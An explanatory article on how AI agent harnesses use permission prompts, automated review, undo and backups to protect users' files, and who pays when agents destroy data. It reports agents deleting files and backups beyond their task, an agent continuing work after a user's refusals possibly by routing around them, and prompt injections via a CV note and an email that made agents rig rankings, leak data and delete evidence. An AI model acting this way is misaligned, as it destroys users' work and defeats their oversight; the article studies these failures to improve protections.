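When neither a default setting nor a marketplace's review has established whether an action is safe, many harnesses show the user a permission prompt. The same prompt protects some users more than others, depending on what they know and how many prompts they have already answered that day.

### Four steps to a refusal

A prompt prevents a loss only if the user notices it, understands the action, foresees its effect and is willing to refuse.

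A Codex prompt reproduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how hard it can be for users to understand the action they are asked to approve. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a script that checked whether the file existed, changed it with a text-editing program called sed, and then searched it for the old and new words. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about "sed -i", the form of the command that overwrites a file. Someone who knows sed can see that this permission might cover much more than one word in one file, but most people would not understand the prompt.

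Shorter commands aren't always clearer. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. An expert who hasn't read that file can't predict the effect much better than a novice can.

Refusing permission also has drawbacks, because the work may stop and the user may not know whether the agent needed the permission. A novice has more reason than an expert to assume that the request is necessary.

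The steps multiply, like the barriers to a safe installation. In this hypothetical example, each percentage is the share of people who manage a step after managing all the earlier ones:

| | Expert | Novice | Novice with a plain-language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompt | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Understands the action | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Foresees the effect | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Refuses | 90% | 80% | 80% |
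| Stops the harmful action | 26% | 11% | 36% |

The novice reads far more of the prompts than the expert but stops fewer than half as many harmful actions. When the prompts use plain language, the novice stops more than three times as many harmful actions as before, and more than the expert. Plain language probably would not help real users this much, because people often approve actions they understand.

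### What phone makers learned

Phone makers had to design permission prompts before makers of AI agents did. Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and owners had to accept all of them or go without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that most owners paid no attention to the list and that very few understood the permissions well. The list also appeared too late, after people had already decided to install the app.

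Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps used their permissions on people's phones in daily life, then asked the owners what they thought (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). Most would have blocked at least some of the access, and their objections depended on the situation. For example, an owner who accepts a map app reading the phone's location during a drive may not want it to do so overnight.

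Android 6, released in 2015, asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them. The phone's owner could connect the request with something they had just tried to do, and could refuse camera access and still use the app. But the answer usually applied to later uses too, including ones the owner never saw, and each request interrupted them.

The problem of later uses is worse with agents than with phone apps, because an app has a fixed purpose, while an agent may use the same tool for a different purpose every day. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and chooses "Always Allow" to avoid more prompts. The permission covers the search tool, not the folder, so the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking.

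### An experiment with 113 people

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well US residents who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent. Each participant supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, in which the agent handled email and a calendar in the morning, an airport trip in the afternoon and the remaining travel tasks in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

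After exclusions, 113 people remained in three groups:

- **Approving everything:** 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** 44 people relied on a language model that had let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

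All the prompts described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved, so nobody had to interpret a command.

| | Approving everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

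People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. In all three groups, nearly all the required actions went ahead.

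### Why "ask" led to more approvals

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the choice between "allow" and "never". They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to prompts, where participants approved 133.

The rule-writers approved 67% of their 199 prompts, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. If the rule-writers had also approved only 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the other group did. The problem was therefore how they answered the prompts, not their "allow" rules.

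The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people with rules saw prompts only for actions they had assigned to "ask". Their "never" rules may have already removed the actions they would have refused, but that could explain only part of the gap. At the 40% rate, people would approve about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 were among the 199 that reached prompts, the approval rate there would be only 50%.

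The gap also appeared for every kind of overreach:

| Overreach | Approving everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
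| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

(These are the shares of prompts that participants approved.)

Hurried clicking doesn't seem to explain it, because people who wrote rules spent an average of about 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 7.9 for people who approved everything. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a prompt as proof that the rules were working. The experiment doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right.

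Participants' earlier intentions were a weak guide to their answers to permission prompts. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example, then chose "ask" for the category and saw a prompt for the matching overreach. Participants approved 24 of these prompts.

Choosing "ask" was still understandable. A blanket "never" for spending would also have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking any required actions. But participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

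The automated review had a similar weakness. The model referred every case of overreach to the user, and users approved 46% of them. Blocking the ten actions it referred to users would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions.

Participants in all three groups reported high control over the agent, with no reliable difference between groups, so novices may not realize when their rules protect them poorly.

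### How far the experiment goes

The participants had nothing at stake, and real users might behave differently. They might refuse a $25 lounge pass more often when spending their own money, or approve it more often when tired and late for a flight. The study also counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, although a call to confirm the flight would bother few travellers. Excluding that call hardly changes the comparison, with approval rates of 32% for people who approved everything and 61% for people with their own rules.

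Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random and then recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among the people recruited first, however, the gap compared with approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 points.

An 18-action day is also too short to reveal much about approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts start approving them without reading them. Someone who must answer hundreds of prompts may not keep blocking 60% of overreach. Because Yan excluded software workers, the experiment can't show whether experts would have done better.

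### How practitioners answer prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied more experienced users in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

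Practitioners seem to know which requests to check carefully. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator access. A novice may not recognise a request for this access, because it can be a single extra word, "sudo", at the start of a command.

These are people's own descriptions of their behaviour, and Yan's participants often approved what they had earlier said they would never allow. Practitioners may do the same under pressure. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

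A refusal may not stop an agent from seeking the same result another way. After one interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action, such as opening a particular password file, and ruling out a whole approach, such as anything that needs their password.

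The user's permission decisions played a part in 105 of the file misuse reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt told the user too little. Six reports involved both. Better wording could have helped directly in the 31 cases, but in the other 74 it could have helped only by persuading users to leave the prompts on.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

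Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't show that they are careless, because if only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user should approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so people may find it easier to judge. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

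Anthropic measured attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers caught the command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Asking people to check every command it approved would therefore have added very little, at least with prompts like these.

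One weakness of the test is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, and the published results aren't broken down by expertise. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were equally low at the start.

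Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This agrees with the experiment, but people may choose different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic has since made automated review the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

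The testers' 13.6% is lower than the 59.6% that Yan's participants blocked, but the tasks were too different to show that novices are more careful than professionals. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were overreach and every prompt was in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people probably look less carefully for something they rarely find.

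### Experience and expertise

Experienced users more often let agents act without asking permission. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder based on Anthropic's data, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

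That strategy suits someone who can recognise a bad step while it is happening. But a deletion may be over in seconds, so even a skilled observer can be too late. Someone who has run 750 sessions is used to the product but may not understand their computer. A novice who uses an agent every day may also stop reading prompts without having learned what to watch for.

Experts may have another reason to turn prompts off. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical message from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. If the harness asked permission for every action, the expert would see more than twice as many prompts per message as the novice.

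In that study, an "expert" was someone who knew the subject of the task, whether or not they could program. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert when writing a Python script to reconcile accounts. Faced with a permission prompt, the same accountant may not know whether to approve a Python command, but can easily judge a request to overwrite the March accounts.

No published study seems to compare how novices and experts answer the same permission prompts. The closest is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people notice when someone has manipulated their agent. The study recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak information and delete the evidence.

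Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "unsure" as noticing. Participants saw one of three warnings, and this table gives the share of tasks in which they noticed something:

| Warning | IT professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% |
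| An alert that interrupted suspicious output | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li, Dai and colleagues call the professionals' lower scores an "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take its methods for granted. That is plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. With the single notice, the percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 of 342 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in the professionals' favour to 7 points in the other users' favour, even before allowing for each person having done three tasks.

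Most of the other users had degrees, and nearly everyone in the study used AI regularly, so they weren't novices either. The results are therefore no evidence that technical expertise helps people notice a manipulated agent, but they don't establish that it hurts. They are also weak evidence about prompts, because noticing an odd result after a task is different from refusing an action before it happens.

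### Lessons from browser warnings

Browsers warned people about dangerous websites long before AI agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed about 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. People heeded most of the warnings about malware and phishing, so the common belief that everyone ignores security warnings was wrong. They were much more likely to click through Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. These warnings often appeared because the operator of an honest site had made a mistake.

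Some technically advanced groups, such as Linux users, clicked through certain warnings more often than other people. They may have been better at recognising false alarms, or just more confident. The data covers what people clicked but not who came to harm, so it can't show whether that confidence was justified.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning. The team tried to write a warning that people would understand and largely failed. But the new design also made the safe choice a prominent button and the risky one harder to find, and many more people chose the safe one. This is encouraging for novices, because it means a warning can protect people who don't understand it.

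Salerno and colleagues note that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. This weakens any warning design. A browser can limit habituation by warning only when it has found something wrong with a site. But an agent that asks before every command shows users many prompts about harmless actions, so users learn that "yes" is nearly always the right answer.

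### The warnings that agents show

Agent makers use several kinds of warning, some of which closely resemble designs that have worked badly elsewhere. OpenClaw shows a warning during installation, after the owner has decided to go ahead, as Android did with its old permission list. In the experiment on manipulated agents, only 24% of people given a single notice at the start noticed it.

Some products put the warning in the name of a setting. Claude Code's command for turning off every permission prompt contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it unsafe in most situations. Even so, by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions were starting without prompts. The name may still deter novices who come across the setting on their own.

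Users notice more problems when an alert interrupts them than when they see a single notice, particularly if the problem is easy to check. In Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment, people writing cover letters noticed something wrong in 6% of tasks with the single notice and 40% with the alert. For travel bookings, where noticing a problem required comparing prices and routes, the rate rose only from 8% to 15%. Each alert figure covers only about 20 people. The study also gives conflicting sizes for its three groups, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

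Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of tasks. Many people who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Yan's participants similarly felt in control while approving overreach.

Permission controls can mislead users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that needed permission, while its agent mode used a remote browser in which the researchers could not set any permissions. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session.

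An expert might discover these differences by testing the product or reading its logs, but a novice is more likely to trust the "Needs approval" label. The products have probably changed since, but a user can't make a sensible decision about a permission if the label doesn't match what the agent does.

### Which prompts are worth showing

The best-supported change is to prompt users less often, though some evidence points the other way. In Yan's short experiment, the people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach. The argument for fewer prompts comes from longer sessions, such as those in which Anthropic's testers became steadily worse at catching danger. For someone who gives an agent two small tasks a week, a prompt before each action may still be useful.

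How a system handles an action that looks dangerous matters at least as much as how many prompts it shows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If it asks the user about all 1,000, a user who does as well as Anthropic's testers would stop between one and two of the ten. An automated reviewer as good as Anthropic's would catch about nine. If the reviewer then asked the user about those nine, and the user refused as often as Yan's participants did with automated review, the user would stop only about five. These rates come from different people doing different tasks, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that asking the user about a detected danger instead of blocking it can lose nearly half of the protection.

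Blocking the action by default and letting the user override the block avoids much of this. It amounts to a prompt with refusal preselected, so the action stays blocked if the user ignores it. None of these agent experiments tested a preselected refusal, and the best evidence for it is Chrome's redesign. A preselected refusal should help novices most, since they don't have to understand the danger to avoid it, but it should also help experts who have stopped reading the prompts.

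When the safe answer is preselected and the reviewer wrongly blocks an action, a novice may abandon legitimate work rather than override the block. Frequent blocks, like strict defaults, may also lead people to turn the protection off. Harnesses should therefore block only actions that the user cannot easily undo, such as sending a document or making a payment.

The prompts that remain should describe consequences. "Delete 212 photos that have no other copy" gives a novice something to judge and saves an expert from working it out. Yan's results show that clear descriptions aren't enough, because participants approved plenty of overreach they could easily understand. A prompt could also state whether the action was part of the original request (for example, "You didn't ask for this"), so that users don't have to remember what they asked for.

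Describing consequences reliably is difficult. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as deleting and spending. In a simulation, "never" rules based on its labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The program classified tools only by their descriptions, but the same file-management tool may list a folder in one call and empty it in another. A harness has to examine the particular action, and preferably its effect on the files, before it can describe the consequences to the user.

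Prompts could also offer narrower permissions than "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* tests a system that lets the user approve, for example, only files from one folder for one recipient, and asks again if the agent goes beyond that. In a trial, the 16 participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in an ordinary system, and 15 preferred the new design. The trial was small and the researchers were testing their own system. But so many of Yan's participants probably chose "ask" because "allow" and "never" were both too broad, and this design addresses that problem.

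For a few actions, it may be better not to offer an override in the prompt. Anthropic's automated review never approves sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To send them, users have to leave the automated review mode or run the command themselves. This protects them from a careless click, though not from an attacker who talks them into switching modes.

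## Undo, backups and the cost of recovery

The same deletion can take one person an hour to fix and destroy a year of another's work, depending on what copies they have. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his entire current syllabus, then blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered everything from the old versions that Dropbox keeps, according to Cross (2026), *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Dropbox is a consumer service that takes little technical skill to use. If Baude had kept the notes only on his laptop, he might have had to write them again.

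A synced folder rarely holds a whole drive, though. To restore a wiped drive, the owner needs a full copy somewhere else, such as on a network storage device, a small box of disks connected to the home network. *Achieving Resilience* (Wunder, Wash and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,423 people in Germany, the UK and the US, and its figures imply that only about 6% of desktop users and 4% of laptop users back up to network storage.

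Many victims of agent failures had no usable copy of what they lost. Among the cases with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31% were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%.

These shares probably don't apply to everyone. The study's example of an easy recovery is a single command in Git, a tool that developers use routinely but most other people have never installed. A novice with the same damage could easily face a harder recovery. But the true share of permanent losses could be below 40%, because people who restore a file in a minute have little reason to write about it.

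### What a backup can't bring back

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a user can exactly reverse an agent's action only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A deleted private file can meet all three conditions. A payment usually fails the second, because the bank or the recipient has to cooperate. A sent message fails the third, because deleting it, even from the recipient's inbox, doesn't make the recipient forget what they read.

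A leaked password also fails the third condition, but an owner who knows about the leak can limit the damage by changing the password. This stops further use, though it doesn't recover anything a thief has already copied. Expertise probably helps a lot, because an expert is more likely to know which passwords and keys the agent could read and how to replace them.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the least reversible of their five classes. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 matched the new ratings, and most of the other tools were rated harder to undo than in the draft.

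Researchers have done little work on reversing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

Delaying an action is often easier than reversing it. Email programs offer "undo send" by holding a message for a few seconds before sending it. A harness could hold an agent's messages for longer, perhaps until the user next looks at the screen, although this wouldn't work for urgent replies.

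### When syncing copies the deletion

A syncing service keeps a folder identical on several devices and on the company's servers, so the files survive if a laptop breaks or is stolen. But if an agent deletes a file, the service normally deletes it from every device, often within seconds. One of the 290 reports describes an agent that destroyed irreplaceable personal documents in Apple's iCloud.

Baude got the files back because Dropbox stores old versions as well as syncing current ones. Consumer services typically keep deleted files for about 30 days. That was long enough for Baude, who noticed the same day, but a teacher who opens a set of notes once a year could easily discover a deletion too late.

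The old versions also have to be somewhere the agent can't delete them. Cross makes this point and mentions a reported case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live data and backups. A home user has the same problem if the backup drive stays plugged in, or if the agent works in a browser where the user is signed in to the syncing service. Unplugging the drive between backups solves the first problem, but the user then has to remember to plug it back in.

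### Who has a backup

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 86% of people backed up something on at least one device. In a survey for the drive maker Western Digital, reported by TechSpot, 87% of people backed up their data. Both figures include people who save only some of their files.

Age matters, but in opposite directions for computers and phones. Wunder and colleagues estimated these chances that a man of a given age backs up his device:

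| Age | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58% | 80% |
| 45 | 68% | 60% |
| 72 | 77% | 37% |

The laptop column conflicts with a survey for the backup company Backblaze (2021), in which 31% of computer owners aged 65 and over had never backed up all their data, compared with 20% of all owners. The surveys asked different questions. Someone who saves only photographs counts as backing up in Wunder and colleagues' survey but not in Backblaze's. Wunder and colleagues also recruited through websites that pay people to do online tasks, and older people who use those sites are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age.

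People with higher incomes were more likely to back up their laptops and phones. People in the highest of 11 income categories were almost 20% more likely to back up their phones than people in the lowest. Backblaze's *The 2022 Backup Survey* (2022) similarly found that 13% of US households earning over $100,000 made daily backups, compared with 6% of those earning between $50,000 and $74,900. Backblaze sells backups, so it has an interest in showing that people need more of them, but that wouldn't obviously distort the difference between income groups.

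The evidence on expertise is thinner. Wunder and colleagues cite a study of US students by Redmiles and Hargittai that found a strong relationship between internet skills and how often people made backups. In Wunder and colleagues' own survey, people who didn't back up their laptops most often said they had never thought about it (32%), while 27% said they didn't know how, 21% thought it was too complicated and 11% said it was too expensive (people could give several reasons). A free backup service would help few of these people unless somebody also switched it on for them.

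People often have problems restoring data from a backup. Of the 276 people who had done so, only 47% had no problems. For 24%, the backup was out of date or incomplete, and 6% didn't know how to use it. If the 74% of laptop users who have a backup had problems at the same rate, only about 35% of all laptop users could expect a trouble-free recovery. Some of the others would still get their files back, but with more work.

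### The cost of getting help

Of the people surveyed, 656 had lost data and wanted it back, and 70% of them never recovered all of it. About half of the 656 (306 people) asked someone for help. Of those, 56% went to professional IT support and 47% to friends or family; some asked both.

Only 71 people paid for help. Of these, 48 thought the price was reasonable, 19 thought it was too high and four considered it a bargain. These figures leave out anyone who was put off by the price, so they don't show that most people can afford professional recovery. One participant had considered paying but "could not justify the cost". Wunder and colleagues asked whether the price seemed reasonable, not how much it was, so their survey can't show recovery costs as a share of income.

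At least 99 people consulted professional IT support without paying for it. Some may have had a warranty or an employer's IT department. If so, access to help can matter as much as money, and a self-employed person with the same damaged laptop might have had to pay.

Most of these losses involved faulty devices, and only 13% of people had deleted files by accident, so the results may not carry over to agents. Files can be easier to recover from a working computer than from a broken one. But a working computer may also overwrite the deleted files, and many solid-state drives clear the space soon after a deletion. After that, even a customer who can pay a professional may be unable to get the files back.

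### What undo covers now

Windows and macOS move a file to the trash when someone deletes it in File Explorer or Finder. Agents often use the standard deletion commands instead, which skip the trash. The trash doesn't help with overwritten files either, because the file stays in its folder and only its contents change. Windows File History and Apple's Time Machine keep older versions, but the owner normally has to supply a drive and turn them on.

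Some agents have their own undo function. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user request, and the user can later return the files to that point. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days by default. The snapshots cover only changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. They can't restore a file that Claude deletes or moves by running a command, and they don't cover most edits by subagents (helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job).

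This gap is serious because a single command can delete far more than an editing tool normally changes. A checkpoint would help after a bad edit to one document, but it probably wouldn't have saved the 700 GB home directory that a script wiped in August.

| | File deleted by a command | Overwritten file | What the user needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | Usually lost | Lost | Nothing |
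| Syncing with old versions | Recoverable for a limited time | Recoverable for a limited time | An account, with the file in the synced folder |
| Separate backup | Recoverable as of the last backup | Recoverable as of the last backup | A drive or subscription |
| Claude Code checkpoint | Lost | Recoverable if Claude used its editing tools | Nothing |

ITPro reported that Anthropic made Claude Cowork ask before permanent deletions and, at its launch, urged people to keep separate backups of the files they gave it. That is good advice, but it makes recovery the responsibility of users, who are the least likely to have prepared for it.

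Two research projects try to cover more. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a one-command undo for its last 50 file operations. The agent also keeps a hidden history of each step, separate from the user's own Git records, so the user doesn't need to know Git. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal assistants, stores a way to reverse each reversible action. These records take up to half of the computer's memory by default, and the user can't undo an action once its record is dropped.

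### Holding changes back until the user agrees

YoloFS, the experimental file system from the researchers who collected the 290 reports, works at a lower level than any of these. It handles every file operation the agent performs, whether the agent uses an editing tool or a command. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices:

1. When the agent edits an invoice, YoloFS makes a copy and applies the edit to that. When the agent deletes one, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place.
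2. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, in case going back was the mistake.
4. At the end, the user sees the overall result and can accept it, discard it or decide later. The originals change only if the user accepts, and the agent can't accept on the user's behalf.

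YoloFS can't undo the reading of a password, so if nobody answers its prompt about a sensitive file in time, it refuses access.

Existing tools can recover files after an agent's mistake, but they have limits. Git tracks only the files its user has selected, and it stores their history in a folder that the agent can delete. Rolling back the whole disk to an earlier snapshot would restore lost invoices, but it could also discard a letter the user wrote since the snapshot.

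To test whether agents would notice their own damage, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program that tidies code layout also deleted documentation. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks without YoloFS, but when it had YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for trouble. For example, after a code-checking program deleted two files, Claude remarked that this was unusual for such a tool and reversed the deletion.

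In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage as part of the job. One set-up script had replaced a project's settings, and Claude judged the new ones safe and expected. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to reject, but the researchers didn't test whether people would reject them. A novice who saw that Claude found nothing wrong would probably accept them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easier to spot than it would be among thousands of photographs.

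On the 112 routine tasks, where success matched the baseline, YoloFS cut the average number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex with its usual sandbox also averaged 0.4. The count includes permission requests during the work but not the final review, so these numbers overstate the total saving in effort. Since YoloFS runs only on Linux and the researchers tested it only with coding agents, nobody knows how well it would work for a person sorting invoices on a Windows laptop.

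### Should undo be automatic?

Automatic undo requires less of novices than any other protection for their files. They only have to notice that something is missing and know where to click. A permission prompt requires them to predict what a command will do, and a backup requires them to prepare for a loss they may never have considered. Automatic undo also protects experts who have stopped reading prompts.

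The final review in YoloFS reduces this advantage somewhat. If an agent reorganises 3,000 photographs, the user gets a very long list of changes, and many people will accept it unread, as they do with prompts. A consumer version could instead apply the changes immediately and keep the originals for 30 days somewhere the agent can't reach. Most users would then never have to review anything. But mistakes would also take effect immediately, so a colleague could open the wrong version of a shared document before anyone noticed.

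Keeping originals takes space. Someone whose disk is full may ask an agent to delete old videos, but the disk will stay full until the originals are removed too. Cheaper laptops tend to have smaller drives, so a fixed storage limit would give their owners less time to recover files. A harness could reduce the problem by keeping documents and photographs longer than files the user can download again, and by warning the user before it discards the last copy of anything.

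Keeping copies of deleted files also creates a privacy risk. A person who deletes a medical letter from a shared family computer may want it gone that day, but a hidden copy would remain. The user therefore needs a way to delete files permanently that the agent cannot use. Encrypting the saved copies would help protect them from other people who use the computer, but not from someone who knows the owner's password.

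Restoring an old version can itself destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it afterward, and then tried several ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole original file erased the later changes. A method that merged the versions kept those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, and stopped for a decision when the two overlapped. For novices, the simplest answer is probably to save the recovered file beside the current one under a different name. This may leave some clutter, but restoring a file can't then erase their work.

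A reliable undo button might also make people less careful. Someone who has recovered from several bad deletions may let the agent do more, including send email and make payments, which the button doesn't cover. Harness makers could require separate permission for these actions, so that letting an agent edit files without asking doesn't also let it send them to anyone.

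## Who pays under today's contracts and law

When an agent deletes files that no backup can restore, the owner can only seek compensation. Suppose a parent asks a local agent to sort 15 years of family photographs, and the agent deletes them. A data recovery firm charges the parent $700 and recovers half. The thousands still missing have no market price. The parent could seek payment from the companies behind the model, the harness and the operating system, the author of any add-on involved, a bank or an insurer. Today the parent will probably get little or nothing from any of them.

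### What users agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic each supply a model and a harness, so someone who uses ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork deals with one company for both. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and tell them not to rely on any action without checking it independently. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that most people can't reliably check an agent's actions.

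Both companies supply their services "as is". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and Anthropic's terms exclude even direct ones. If a court refuses to enforce these exclusions, a cap still limits the payment. OpenAI's cap is $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, while Anthropic's is $100 or six months' fees. Google's general terms, which cover the consumer version of Gemini, set the cap at $200 or 12 months' fees, according to Loyal Agents, a comparison of AI companies' terms. For people who have subscribed for at least a year, the caps work out as follows:

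| | Free user | Pays $20 a month | Pays $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 | $1,200 |
| Google | $200 | $240 | $2,400 |

Microsoft's services agreement of 2023 had a lower cap, at one month's fee or $10 for a free service.

Caps based on fees favour people who can afford expensive plans. If the parent won a case against OpenAI, they could recover the whole $700 on a $200-a-month plan but only $100 on a free plan, even if the photographs were worth the same in both cases.

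An OpenClaw owner has even fewer companies to turn to. OpenClaw's developers publish it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software but supplies it "as is" and excludes liability for damages. The owner also needs a model and usually connects one with an API key, a code that gives other software access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their business terms to API access, so a hobbyist who wants an agent to sort photographs may have agreed to a contract meant for companies.

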